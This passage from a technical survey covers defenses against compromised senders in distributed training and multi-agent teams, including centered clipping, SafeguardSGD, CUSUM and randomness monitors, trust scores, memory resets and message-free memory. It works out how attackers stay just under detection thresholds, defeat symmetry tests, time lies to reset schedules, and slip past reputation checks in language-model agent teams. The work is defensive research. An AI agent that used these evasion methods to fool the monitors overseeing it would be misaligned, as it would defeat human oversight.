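Here n is the number of workers, δ is the compromised share and σ² is the variance of honest gradients. The gradient is zero at a minimum of the loss, so a small value means training has nearly settled. The bound halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples and approaches zero, whereas the error of rules that ignore workers' identities does not. With five compromised workers among 25, the term 1/n + δ is 0.24, compared with 0.04 with none compromised, so training needs about six times as many rounds to reach the same bound.

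The proof assumes that the compromised workers stay the same and that honest workers differ only by random noise. It also sets 1 − β proportional to the step size. When the parameters move slowly, a gradient from many rounds ago is still nearly correct, so a long average does little harm.

### Clipping around the previous result

Karimireddy and colleagues paired momentum with a new aggregation rule, centered clipping. It starts from a reference v, normally the previous round's result, and computes

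v_new = v + (1/n) · Σ (m_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖m_i − v‖)

Centered clipping counts a message in full if it is within distance τ of the reference. If a message is farther away, the rule shortens its difference from the reference to length τ, so no sender can move the result by more than τ/n in one round. Unlike a median, the rule keeps part of every rare gradient. In a test on handwritten digits where each digit was half as common as the one before, centered clipping avoided the 75% accuracy limit of median-based rules, which learned only the two most common digits.

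Clipping uses the previous result but doesn't track which sender sent each message, so without momentum the lower bound still applies. In the running example, suppose the target moves at a constant speed and one of the seven senders always reports a value exactly τ above the previous result. The result then settles about 0.25 m too high if τ is 1 m, and about 0.21 m too high if τ is tiny. A smaller τ slows the honest senders' corrections as much as it slows the attacker.

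Karimireddy and colleagues tested the combination on CIFAR-10 images with 25 workers. Momentum improved most rules under most attacks, and centered clipping with momentum performed almost as well as training without an attack. They published these results only as curves, but *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) gives numbers for a similar set-up with five compromised workers. The table shows test accuracy under the steady shift of Baruch and colleagues and under a new attack aimed at centered clipping.

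| Rule | Steady shift, no momentum | Steady shift, β = 0.99 | New attack, no momentum | New attack, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered clipping, τ = 1 | 36.9% | 84.6% | 22.8% | 48.9% |
| Centered clipping, τ = 0.1 | 40.7% | 80.1% | 20.3% | 64.8% |
| Geometric median | 31.9% | 72.3% | 37.8% | 52.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 49.6% | 82.9% | 60.7% | 65.9% |

Under the steady shift, momentum raised accuracy by 33 to 48 points. Clipping alone did worse than a trimmed mean.

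In a comparison missing from the earlier experiments on the steady shift, Özfatura and colleagues also attacked a trimmed mean with shifts of the usual size but reversed the direction every round. Training converged normally, which is the most direct evidence that the attack's harm comes from accumulation. The ordinary attack keeps its direction as a side effect of following the spread among honest workers, which changes slowly. Momentum makes the shifts smaller but even steadier in direction. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, consecutive shifts scored 0.94 without momentum and 0.999 with momentum at β = 0.99.

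### A reference that the attacker can move

The new attack exploits the use of the previous round's result as the reference point for clipping. A compromised worker can estimate that result from the change in the model if it knows or guesses the step size. A false message close to that result lies within the clipping radius, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The message pulls the new result slightly in the attacker's direction, and that result becomes the next reference point.

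Centered clipping also measures only a message's distance from the reference, not its direction. Özfatura and colleagues measured how well messages aligned with the reference, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 the same direction. With β at 0.9 and τ at 1, the false messages scored 0.44 and the honest average only 0.07, so a defender who took agreement with the past as a sign of honesty would have trusted the wrong workers.

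Accuracy under centered clipping drops sharply as more workers are compromised. With β at 0.99 and τ at 1, it was 85.1% when one worker in 25 used the new attack, 79.6% with two and 65.9% with three. Three in 25 is a slightly smaller share than the one in seven in the running example.

These losses don't contradict the convergence proof. The experiments clipped once per round, and the guarantee for a single clip requires a reference close to the honest average. Shi and colleagues make a similar assumption. The attack breaks it by pulling the reference away from that average. Clipping repeatedly within a round can repair a bad reference, but the proof establishes this only when at most 10% of workers are compromised, so it doesn't apply when five workers in 25 or one in seven are compromised.

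Özfatura and colleagues proposed a defense that makes the reference hard to predict. The server sorts workers by how closely their messages align with the reference, then forms small groups that each mix workers with high and low alignment. It clips each group's average in turn, updating the reference after each one. With β at 0.9, accuracy was close to its level without an attack. The method is weaker when several compromised workers are in the same group, and it was tested only against attacks that were not designed to defeat it.

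Another approach is to clip around a reference that other senders can't set directly. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) describes a method for networks with no central server, in which each agent clips its neighbours' messages around its own value and drops suspicious links at random. Earlier methods of this type needed clipping thresholds that depend on quantities unavailable in a real network, but this one computes its clipping radius from known properties of the problem. An agent in training has its own data to keep its value roughly right, but the receiver in the running example has no observations of the target, so it has no independent value to clip around.

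Other recent work strengthens the averaging. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) applies momentum twice, and its method converged quickly under four kinds of attack with 8 of 20 workers compromised. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) varied the amount of momentum in a newer training method, including under an attack that adapts to the defense. In its harder tests, the geometric median did better than a rule based on averaging but still had large losses. The reported advantage is limited to the attacks and budgets tested.

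### Lists of suspects that the server clears

A server can also keep each worker's record itself and exclude workers whose records look wrong. In SafeguardSGD, which Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) introduce in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, the server adds up each worker's gradients over a window of rounds. It finds a worker whose sum is close to those of more than half of the workers, then excludes any worker whose sum is too far from that one. A constant bias adds up faster than honest noise, so a long enough window separates them. SafeguardSGD uses a short window and a long one together.

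In the CIFAR-10 test, four of ten workers were compromised. Training with only the honest workers reached 91.7% accuracy. Under the steady shift, SafeguardSGD reached about 91.8%, while the median reached 21.4%.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues then designed an attack to stay just under their own threshold. The server detected none of the compromised workers, and accuracy fell to 89.3%. A slightly stronger version began to trigger exclusions and did no lasting harm. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes instead of ten, accuracy was 60.0% under the hidden attack and 68.0% under the steady shift. A threshold therefore limits the damage from a careful attacker but does not eliminate it.

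In the running example, one honest sender's errors typically add up to about 10 m over 100 steps, so a cautious receiver might set the threshold at 30 m. An attacker who overstates by just under 0.3 m at every step would pass. This shifts the median by about 0.09 m per step, or 9 m over the window, compared with the 20 m that an attacker could cause without the threshold. If the receiver then starts a new window, the attacker can repeat the same bias, so the drift keeps growing in proportion to time, at the lower rate.

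Clearing the list also readmits honest workers that failed temporarily, and it lets the defense tolerate compromised and honest workers swapping identities between windows. SafeguardSGD still performed well under the steady shift when the server cleared the list every six passes through the data. Karimireddy and colleagues object that permanent exclusion is risky and that periodic clearing is sensitive to the choice of window. Setting the thresholds is also difficult in practice, since Allen-Zhu and colleagues did so by first running the task on an honest worker.

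In a small test, tracking each sender's messages over time caught larger biases but missed smaller ones. Argyrou, Bahroun and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator*, trained a fire detector across five cameras, one of them compromised. They used SafeguardSGD, which tracked the cameras' messages over windows of 10 and 30 rounds. It excluded the compromised camera after about 17 rounds when the camera halved its gradient every round, and after 28 rounds when the cut was 30%. It never excluded the camera for cuts of 20% or less. Krum, which keeps no record of past messages, kept choosing the compromised camera's message in about 35% of rounds when the gradient was cut by 40–50%.

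But in the test with halved gradients, accuracy averaged over the two classes was 95.5% with SafeguardSGD and 95.4% with Krum. A halved gradient still points in the right direction, so this attack mostly slowed learning. The test shows that a windowed record can detect a subtle, persistent deviation, but it provides little evidence about whether such a record protects against harmful ones.

### What averaging does to agents' messages

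All these measurements come from training, where the correct message changes slowly. A moving target can change speed at any step, and an average takes time to reflect the change. Suppose the target in the running example starts moving at 1 m per step, and the receiver averages each teammate's reports before taking the median. The table gives the largest drift that one compromised sender can cause over 100 steps, and how far the remembered position lags behind the moving target even without an attack.

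| β | Honest spread | Largest drift after 100 steps | Lag after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m | 20 m | 0 m |
| 0.5 | 0.58 m | 12 m | 1 m |
| 0.9 | 0.23 m | 4.6 m | 9 m |
| 0.99 | 0.07 m | 1.4 m | 63 m |

With β at 0.99, the lag is three times as large as the drift that the averaging was meant to prevent. The lag is proportional to the target's speed, so at 0.1 m per step it would be only about 6 m. If the target stops, the lag eventually disappears, because the averages keep passing on the earlier movement until the receiver catches up. But a receiver that must act while the target is moving will use an out-of-date position.

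The receiver can avoid the delay by averaging deviations instead of reports. At each step it takes the median of the raw reports and updates a running average of each teammate's difference from that median. A sudden movement of the target appears in all seven reports, so it cancels out in the differences. With β at 0.9, a teammate that always overstates by 1 m soon has an average deviation of about +0.8 m, while the honest teammates mostly stay within half a metre of zero. The receiver could subtract the average deviation from that teammate's next report, raise an alarm, or reduce its trust in that teammate.

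This approach treats lasting disagreement as error. Suppose six teammates watch the target through fog and always report values 1 m too low, while the seventh has a clear view. The seventh's reports deviate from the others' by +1 m on average, as would those of a liar who adds 1 m among accurate teammates. The receiver would therefore subtract 1 m from the only accurate reports it gets, and a longer record would make it more confident in this mistake.

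The same problem appears in training when workers hold different kinds of data. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) notes that the workers' running averages drift apart, which weakens robust aggregation or makes it fail. In tests by Özfatura and colleagues with three of the 25 workers compromised, training with centered clipping reached 65.9% accuracy when the honest workers' data were alike, but only 37.0% when the workers held different mixtures of classes.

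Teammates may also stay silent at some steps, so compromised senders could outnumber the honest ones who send messages. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* addresses the equivalent problem in training, where only some workers take part in each round. The server keeps every worker's last average and includes those of absent workers, so that honest messages remain a majority. But the stored averages are out of date and add variance. For agents tracking a moving target, using old averages would increase the lag.

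### Comparing copies of a message

If the attacker controls communication links rather than teammates, the receiver can detect a false message without any history. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Panagou (2026) address a weakness of the trimmed mean, which can leave false values inside its accepted range and so produce a systematic bias. They study agents that are all honest and exchange parameters during training, while an attacker can alter at most F transmissions per step.

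In this method, each agent sends its parameters to its neighbours, which pass them on to their own neighbours. A receiver can get several copies of one message, one directly and others through a single intermediary. When at least r such routes connect two agents, with r greater than 2F, the receiver accepts the message only if at least r − F copies are identical. With three routes and one altered transmission, the two unaltered copies still match, and the attacker can't produce two matching false ones.

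The false values never enter the average, so no per-step bias remains to accumulate. Lee and Panagou proved that the agents' estimates of future reward, for any fixed behaviour, converge to the same values as without an attack. Trimming methods guarantee only estimates close to those values. The proof assumes that the estimates are linear in their parameters and that the network is suitably connected. It also covers an attacker that chooses different links at each step, which would defeat a defense that relies on each sender's history.

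In a simulation, ten neural-network agents learned to form a circle around a landmark while an attacker altered one or two transmissions per step. The method reached the same reward as training without an attack, but a trimmed mean settled visibly lower.

Acting agents could compare copies of their messages in the same way, though this would require a second round of communication at every step. It would protect the receiver in the running example from an attacker who alters reports in transit, but not from a compromised teammate, which could send the same false report by every route.

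## Can evidence against a sender build up faster than the damage?

Evidence builds up faster than damage when the lie is large, and more slowly when it is small. Halving a constant lie halves the damage per step but cuts the evidence per step to a quarter. A sequential detector, which adds up evidence against a sender over many steps, therefore cannot stop slow drift completely. Under favourable conditions, it can make drift grow with the square root of time instead of in proportion to time. Most of the research is on a single controller reading sensors, not an agent reading teammates' messages, but the arithmetic is much the same.

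### Testing one step or adding up many

A controller usually has a model that predicts each sensor reading. The difference between the reading and the prediction is the residual. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) compares two tests of the residual. Both use z_t, the squared size of the residual relative to normal noise. With m sensors and no attack, z_t averages m.

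The chi-squared test raises an alarm whenever z_t exceeds a threshold α, and it uses only the current step. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − c)

It raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a second threshold, then resets S_t to zero. The constant c allows for honest noise and must be larger than m, because otherwise S_t climbs even without an attack. In a simulation by Murguia and Ruths, S_t grew without limit when c was 5% below m and stayed bounded when c was 5% above. S_t never falls below zero, so a sender cannot build up a negative total during a quiet period to offset later bias.

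Murguia and Ruths then calculated how far an attacker could push the controller's estimate without raising an alarm. Their attacker controls every sensor and knows the model, the readings and the detector's current total. It can hold z_t at α forever under the chi-squared test. Under CUSUM, it can make one large push that brings the total up to the threshold, after which it has to hold z_t at c. In a stable system the effect of the large push fades, and the worst-case deviation under the chi-squared test is √(α/c) times the one under CUSUM.

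This ratio is between 1.5 and 2.1 with two sensors, false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, and c close to its minimum, although the paper's text gives it as two or more. The ratio was 1.28 in a simulated chemical reactor where c was twice its minimum.

This modest gain also requires a stable system. The deviation is unlimited under both tests if errors grow by themselves (a above 1), or if a constant undetected push acts on a memory that adds up movements (a = 1).

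A compromise is to sum z_t over a fixed-length window, as Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017) do in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*. Calculated from the chi-squared distribution for one sensor and a 1% false-alarm rate, the largest constant residual that passes is 2.6 standard deviations with a window of one step, 1.5 with ten steps and 1.2 with 100.

Longer windows bring this limit closer to one standard deviation but never below it, because z_t measures the size of an error but not its direction. CUSUM has the same weakness when it adds up squared residuals. Suppose the receiver in the running example knew the true movement and applied these tests to each teammate. A teammate that overstates by exactly 1 m at every step has a squared error of 1, the same as an honest teammate's average, so none of the tests ever raises an alarm. Yet this lie shifts the median by 0.19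 m per step, nearly the maximum of 0.20 m.

Tunga and colleagues also warn about attackers that raise alarms, but no more often than honest noise would. These attackers can cause arbitrarily large deviations unless the operator adds other checks. A receiver that takes a median of reports already limits this damage.

### Checking which way the errors lean

Without an attack, errors should fall above and below zero equally often and in random order. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo, 2020) presents a monitor that checks both properties. The paper cites a demonstration in which false GPS signals slowly drove a yacht off its route.

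The symmetry test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, ranks the most recent residuals by absolute size, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative residuals separately. The two sums should be similar, and a large difference raises an alarm. The order test counts how often the residuals switch between rising and falling, and raises an alarm if the count is too high or too low.

Bonczek and colleagues simulated a ground vehicle with a compromised speed sensor and tuned every test to a 5% false-alarm rate. In one attack, the residuals were biased to one side and varied less than usual. In the other, the residuals followed a repeating pattern of three rises and a fall. The table shows the share of steps on which each test raised an alarm.

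| Test | No attack | Leaning residuals | Repeating pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | 3.9% | 99.8% | 3.8% |
| Order | 4.9% | 5.1% | 100% |
| Size, one step | 5.2% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Size, cumulative sum | 3.4% | 3.6% | 5.0% |

The leaning attack closely resembles slow drift, and both size tests missed it. In an experiment with a real vehicle, Bonczek and colleagues falsified the vehicle's heading instead. Both attacks steered it into a restricted area without setting off the one-step size test, but the matching randomness test's alarm rate rose.

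These attacks were designed to pass the size tests, without accounting for the new ones. Bonczek and colleagues calculated the best strategy for an attacker that knows about the symmetry test. The attacker pushes at full strength on some steps and sends messages that produce tiny residuals of the opposite sign on the rest. The tiny residuals get the lowest ranks, so it takes many of them to balance a few large ones. In a long window, the attacker can push at full strength on only about 29% of steps. Their formula gives a higher limit for shorter windows, such as 37% for 100 steps at a 5% false-alarm rate.

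In the running example, full-strength lies on 37% of steps would move the remembered position by about 7.4 m in 100 steps, compared with 20 m without the test. Even at 29%, the drift would grow in proportion to time. But this attacker's reports are still too high on average, and a cumulative test that keeps the sign of each error can use that bias as evidence against the sender.

### How far a watched sender can push the receiver

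The figures here are an approximate calculation for the running example, not a measurement. They rest on these assumptions:

- The same teammate is compromised throughout, and the receiver knows who sent each report.
- The compromised teammate adds a constant shift of μ standard deviations to reports that are otherwise honest and noisy.
- The receiver knows what honest reports would average.
- The receiver's memory adds up every median in full.

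For each report, the receiver takes the logarithm of how many times more probable the report is under a shift of μ than under honesty. If the report lies x above the honest average, the result is μx − μ²/2, which is the CUSUM formula with z_t = μx and c = μ²/2. An honest sender produces an average of −μ²/2 units of evidence per step, and a compromised sender that shifts its reports by μ produces an average of +μ²/2. The receiver raises an alarm when the total reaches 6.9 units, the natural logarithm of 1,000, because the reports are then 1,000 times more probable under the attack than under honesty.

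The damage per step is about μ/7, because a small shift to one of the seven reports changes the median only when that report is the middle one, which happens about a seventh of the time.

| Shift | Steps until the alarm | Drift by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 55 | 3.9 m |
| 0.2 m | 345 | 9.9 m |
| 0.1 m | 1,380 | 20 m |

A patient attacker therefore does more damage before it is caught, if the episode lasts long enough. In an episode of fixed length T, the largest shift that typically goes undetected is √(13.8/T). Multiplying this by T/7 gives a drift of about 0.53·√T metres.

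| Steps | Largest shift that typically escapes | Drift with the detector | Typical random error | Drift without the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 m | 5.3 m | 4.6 m | 20 m |
| 400 | 0.19 m | 10.6 m | 9.2 m | 80 m |
| 1,600 | 0.09 m | 21 m | 18 m | 320 m |

With the detector, drift grows at the same rate as the random error and stays only slightly larger. "Typically" means that an attacker at this limit has a roughly even chance of escaping detection. To get better odds, it must lie less.

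The real problem is harder, partly because the receiver does not know μ in advance. If it tunes the test to a shift of 0.5 m, a sender that shifts by less than 0.25 m adds no evidence on average. Chance may still trigger an alarm, but in a long episode the receiver has to raise its threshold to avoid accusing honest teammates. Such a sender can then stay hidden for a very long time while the drift again grows in proportion to T. To keep the growth at √T, the receiver has to look for smaller shifts as its record gets longer, for instance by running several tests side by side.

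An attacker who knows the true movement can also report it with a constant overstatement and no noise. An overstatement of 0.37 m then gives the same average evidence as a noisy report with the same shift, but moves the median twice as much, by about 0.11 m per step. A receiver can counter this by also checking for reports that vary too little.

The receiver in the running example cannot see the target, so it doesn't know what honest reports would average. It could compare each teammate's reports with the average of the other six. That average is also noisy, which reduces the evidence by a seventh. The alarm for a shift of 0.5 m then takes 64 steps instead of 55, and the drift that typically goes undetected in 100 steps rises from 5.3 m to 5.7 m.

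### Trust scores and attackers that take breaks

An attacker can lie less often instead of telling smaller lies. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (Akgün, Aydın and colleagues, 2025) studies this strategy in networks of agents that must agree on a number. At each step, every agent gets a noisy trust score between 0 and 1 for each neighbour and adds it to that neighbour's total. It then accepts messages only from neighbours whose totals are close enough to the highest one.

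The tolerance grows in proportion to √(t·ln t). The totals of honest neighbours drift apart by chance, but only by about √t, so the tolerance eventually covers them. An attacker loses some trust on average with each attack, so it falls outside the tolerance once it has attacked often enough. Akgün and colleagues prove that attackers are eventually excluded for good if their attack rate falls more slowly than 1/√t. An attacker outside this guarantee can attack only about √(t·ln t) times in t steps. Apart from the slowly growing logarithm, this is the same change from T to √T as in the running example.

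In one simulation, 20 honest agents faced 30 attackers. Trust scores averaged 0.7 for honest transmissions and 0.3 for attacks. The honest agents watched for 25 steps before they began to use each other's values. They identified constant attackers after about 20 steps on average, but took longer to identify those that attacked half the time. The attackers that took longest to identify also pulled the final agreement furthest from its correct value.

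Akgün and colleagues have in mind trust scores based on physical evidence, such as the direction of a wireless signal, rather than on the content of messages. This evidence can expose a robot that invents extra identities or misreports its position, but it would not expose a properly connected teammate that overstates a movement by 0.3 m. If the receiver computed trust from the reports themselves, smaller lies would leave a smaller gap between the scores of honest and dishonest senders.

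Taking breaks is a poor strategy for a sender when the receiver uses a median and keeps a complete record. In the running example, a sender that shifts by 2 m on 19% of steps has the same average error as one that always shifts by 0.37 m. But it moves the remembered position by at most 3.7 m in 100 steps, compared with 5.3 m for the constant shift, because the extra size of a large shift has little effect on the median. Breaks help more against detectors that discard old evidence, such as a short window or a cumulative sum that falls back to zero during quiet periods.

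For teams of language models, Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026), in *DART*, combine records of different lengths. A coordinator assigns tasks partly by reputation, which it updates after each task:

new reputation = η × old reputation + (1 − η) × (performance − κ × lifetime failure rate − μ × recent anomaly rate)

The number η sets how slowly old reputation fades, and κ and μ set the weights of the two penalties (this μ is unrelated to the shift above). The recent anomaly rate covers only a window of the latest tasks. An agent that fails ten tasks after 990 successes has a lifetime failure rate of 1%, but a short window would contain mostly failures.

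Kumal and colleagues report that the system isolated both persistent and intermittent attackers, contained 99.3% of malicious outputs and restored the success rate to 99.8%. Its reputation scores depend on checks of finished work, such as comparing answers or running test cases. An agent that passes these checks while sending slightly biased messages would keep a good reputation, so the result does not show that the system can detect slow drift.

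### When the baseline is wrong

The calculation for the running example assumed a known honest baseline. An agent that has to learn its baseline can be certain only of attacks larger than its own errors. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) derives this condition for a single agent. An attacker comes between the agent and its environment and sends false observations generated from a model it learned by watching. The agent has no model of the environment, only estimates of the total reward each action will bring.

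If those estimates are right, the value of an action equals, on average, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The agent averages the mismatch over many steps and raises an alarm if it is too large. This test is guaranteed to detect the attack without false alarms only if

ν·Φ > 2(1 + γ)·ε

Here ν is the share of time the attacker is active, Φ is the smallest mismatch that the errors in its model cause for any state and action, γ is the discount factor, and ε is an upper limit on the error in the agent's own estimates. More observations during the attack remove random noise but do not reduce ε, so an attacker with a small enough ν can escape the guarantee however long the agent watches.

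To keep the guarantee against an attacker that is active only a tenth of the time, the agent needs estimates ten times more accurate. If errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, that takes 100 times as much training. Rani and Franceschetti also prove that the agent's training time must grow in proportion to the time the attacker spends learning. For their method, the ratio between the two depends on (1+γ)²/(1−γ)³, which is about 9 at γ = 0.4 and about 3,600 at γ = 0.9. They confirmed the linear relationship in a small simulation with 11 positions and γ = 0.4.

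A fixed error in the baseline has a similar effect in the running example. Suppose honest sensors may be off by up to 0.1 m, so the receiver tolerates a constant bias of that size. An attacker can then bias its reports by the full 0.1 m at every step without producing any evidence. This adds only 1.4 m of drift in 100 steps, but the drift grows in proportion to time. After about 1,400 steps, it exceeds the √T drift that escapes a detector with a perfect baseline.

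Baselines can also shift as sensors age and conditions change. A receiver could allow for this by comparing each teammate's reports with that teammate's own average over roughly the last 100 steps. But an attacker could then increase its lie by 0.001 m per step. The average would lag the lie by about 0.05 m, so after 1,000 steps the lie would reach 1 m but still look like a deviation of 0.05 m. Warning signs can also weaken in teams of language models. Rani and Franceschetti leave detecting changes in the environment after training to future work.

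### The cost of accusing an honest teammate

A more sensitive detector flags honest senders more often. By a standard approximation, a cumulative test tuned to a shift of 0.37 m, with a threshold of 6.9 units, flags an honest sender about once in 22,000 steps. If the receiver watches seven teammates for shifts in either direction, it gets a false alarm about once in 1,600 steps. Lowering the threshold to 4.6 units would shorten the detection delay by a third but make false alarms roughly ten times as frequent.

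Akgün and colleagues face the same choice in their network. Their upper bound on the probability that an agent wrongly excludes an honest neighbour falls over time. Their proof appears to need a tolerance about 1.4 times wider than the stated minimum, because it drops a factor of 2 from an exponent. The tolerance still grows as √(t·ln t). With the wider tolerance, the probability that an agent with ten neighbours excludes a given honest one is at most 10% at step 100 and 1% at step 1,000. But the agent would need about 50 steps instead of 20 to exclude a constant attacker in their simulation. An agent can readmit a neighbour it wrongly excluded, because it repeats the comparison at every step.

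In the running example, a false accusation helps the real attacker. If the receiver drops one honest teammate, the attacker becomes one of six, and the largest bias it can give the median rises from 0.20 m to 0.25 m per step.

Attackers that work together can make such mistakes more likely. Suppose three of the seven teammates are compromised and all shift their reports by μ, and the receiver compares each report with the average of the other six. Each attacker then appears biased upwards by 2μ/3, and each honest teammate appears biased downwards by μ/2. The evidence against an honest teammate builds up more than half as fast as the evidence against an attacker. If the receiver happens to exclude an honest teammate first, the attackers make up half of the remaining team, and the median no longer limits their influence.

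## Should the receiver's memory be reset, made to fade, or closed to messages?

Resetting the memory, making it fade, and closing it to messages all limit drift, but each is worth doing only if the receiver can get the lost information another way. A memory that is reset or fades loses honest reports along with false ones. The table applies the three defenses to the running example, with a target that moves 1 m per step and a receiver that has no other information about it. The last column shows how much of the target's real movement the memory contains after 100 steps.

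| Memory | Drift caused by the attacker | Movement remembered, out of 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 20 m after 100 steps, still growing | 100 m |
| Cleared every 20 steps | At most 4 m | 20 m just before clearing, 0 m just after |
| Fades by 5% per step | At most 4 m | 20 m |
| Closed to messages | 0 m | 0 m |

Clearing the memory avoids 16 m of drift but loses at least 80 m of real movement. Ignoring the reports would help only if the target moved less per step than the attacker's bias of 0.20 m.

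### Resets need a trustworthy starting point

If the receiver learns the target's true position every 20 steps, perhaps from a brief sighting, it can replace its remembered position instead of erasing it. The drift then climbs to 4 m during each interval and drops to zero at each correction, averaging 2.1 m. Ordinary noise adds a typical error of about 2 m by the end of each interval.

Control engineers use resets against attackers who take over a machine's software. In *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets*, Romagnoli, Krogh and Sinopoli (2018) calculated how long a machine can run before an attacker could push it out of a safe region. Before that time is up, the machine cuts off communication, reloads a trusted copy of its software, and steers itself back to a smaller region near its target state before reconnecting. For a simulated quadrotor, the limit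 was 0.37 seconds. Reloading takes 0.1 seconds of that, leaving 0.27 seconds for normal operation.

The same reasoning gives a reset interval for the receiver. If a fresh position is accurate to 1 m and the task tolerates an error of 5 m, the attacker can add 4 m of error before reaching that limit. At 0.20 m per step that takes 20 steps, and the receiver should reset sooner to leave room for noise the attacker didn't cause.

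To reach even 0.37 seconds, Romagnoli and colleagues had to limit the motors' turning force for roll and pitch to about a fifteenth of its maximum. This slows both an attacker and the quadrotor's normal flight. A receiver that limits how far one combined message can move its memory makes a similar trade-off.

Some systems can restart often because their sensors quickly replace what they lose. *FIRED* (2017) reports that a car engine's controller tolerated a reset every 125 milliseconds and a quadcopter's controller about one per second. Momentum keeps the machine going during the restart, and the controller then measures its surroundings again. But a quadcopter can calibrate its sensors only on the ground, so it has to keep the calibration data through each reset. The remembered position in the running example must also be kept, because the receiver cannot measure it again. *FIRED* suggests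 encrypting such data or moving it to a new place in memory. That would stop an attacker from overwriting the stored position, but not from biasing it through ordinary reports.

### When the attacker knows the schedule

*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) warns that an attacker may repeat an attack after every restart, and proposes randomising the system's operation to make this harder. A slow-drift attacker that lies at every step doesn't need to know the system's schedule, because a constant bias is already its best strategy.

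Knowing the reset schedule helps an attacker more if it can lie only some of the time. An attacker that lies at 5 of every 20 steps, chosen at random, causes an average drift of about 0.5 m. If it knows when the receiver resets, it can lie at the first five steps of each interval. The resulting error of 1 m then lasts until the next reset, which raises the average drift to 0.9 m.

Random reset intervals hide the schedule but raise the cap on drift. With intervals drawn evenly from 10 to 30 steps, the average drift under a constant attack rises only from 2.1 m to about 2.3 m, but the maximum rises from 4 m to 6 m. An interval with no upper limit would remove the cap. *FIRED* draws random intervals from a range the designer considers safe.

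The receiver should also keep its record of evidence against each sender when it clears its memory of the target. A sequential detector typically needs 55 steps to catch a sender that shifts its reports by 0.5 m, so erasing the evidence every 20 steps would usually prevent an alarm.

### How fast an LSTM recovers

A fading memory forgets a little at every step instead of everything at once, and the designer has to choose how fast it fades. Yoshihara and colleagues defined a recovery time for LSTMs, which makes this speed measurable.

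Suppose two copies of a network start in the same state. One receives normal inputs, and the other receives disturbed inputs until step t₀. After that, both receive the same inputs. The recovery time is the number of steps after t₀ until the two outputs stay within a tolerance e of each other from then on. If this never happens, the recovery time is infinite, as it is for a memory that adds up every report in full.

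The exact recovery time depends on the inputs, so Yoshihara and colleagues derived an upper bound that uses only the network's weights. They calculate a worst-case retention factor ρ from the weights and start from D, the largest possible distance between two states within the limits they derive. For a network with one layer, leaving out a correction factor, the bound is about

ln(D·U/e) / ln(1/ρ)

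where U measures how strongly the output responds to the state. If D·U is 1,000 times the tolerance and ρ is 0.95, the bound is about 135 steps.

To control the recovery time, they add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

λ·max(ρ − 1 + ε, 0)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the designer picks ε between 0 and 0.5. The penalty is zero when ρ is at most 1 − ε, so a larger ε makes the network forget faster. Setting ε to 0.05 limits drift to 20 times the per-step bias, according to the drift equation with g = 1.

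In their two-tank test, where water levels ranged from 0 to 10, Yoshihara and colleagues raised both level readings by a fixed amount for about ten steps, then restored them. For comparison, they trained networks on data with random pulses added. The table gives results for disturbances of 1 and 9, and its middle row shows the networks trained with pulses of up to 10.

| Training | Average error on test data | Recovery time | Largest deviation |
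|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.007 | 21.3 and 24.4 | 0.03 and 1.23 |
| With random pulses | 0.012 | 4.5 and 4.9 | 0.26 and 5.88 |
| With the penalty, ε = 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 0.21 and 2.80 |

The published table gives no unit for the recovery times. They are probably in simulated time at 100 steps per unit, which would mean recovery took about 100 steps with the penalty and more than 2,000 without it. The guaranteed limit for the penalised network was 19.3, far above its measured recovery times. The ordinary network had no finite guarantee, although it did recover.

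Faster recovery raised the average error by about 40%, but the last column matters more for slow drift. The penalised network returned to normal sooner, but the disturbance first pushed it seven times as far off course in the milder test and more than twice as far in the stronger one. A slow-drift attacker keeps pushing, so the receiver never gets an undisturbed period in which to recover. Yoshihara and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty isn't designed to reduce the effect of noise directly, and they leave that to future work.

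Recovery time matters once a detector has excluded the compromised sender. If the memory fades by 5% per step, a drift of 4 m then falls below 0.5 m in about 41 steps.

### A memory that takes in no messages

The receiver can avoid storing false messages by storing no messages. ADMAC, the defense that Yu and colleagues designed, does this by leaving messages out of the hidden-state update:

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)

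Messages enter only when the agent chooses its current action. The agent gives every possible action a score, and the list of scores is

v_t = B(h_t) + Σ w_j·M(o_t, m_j)

B gives the scores based on the agent's own memory, and M gives the amounts that message m_j from teammate j adds to or subtracts from them. The weight w_j, between 0 and 1, is the estimated reliability of that message. The agent then turns the scores into probabilities and picks an action. It carries only h_t into the next step, not the messages.

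Yu and colleagues tested ADMAC on three games:

- In Food Collector, agents look for food that carries their own label, and an agent that finds someone else's food broadcasts its coordinates.
- In Predator Prey, agents search a grid for a motionless prey, as Kaman's predators did.
- In Treasure Hunt, each agent knows where its own treasure is but can't collect it, so it has to direct the others there.

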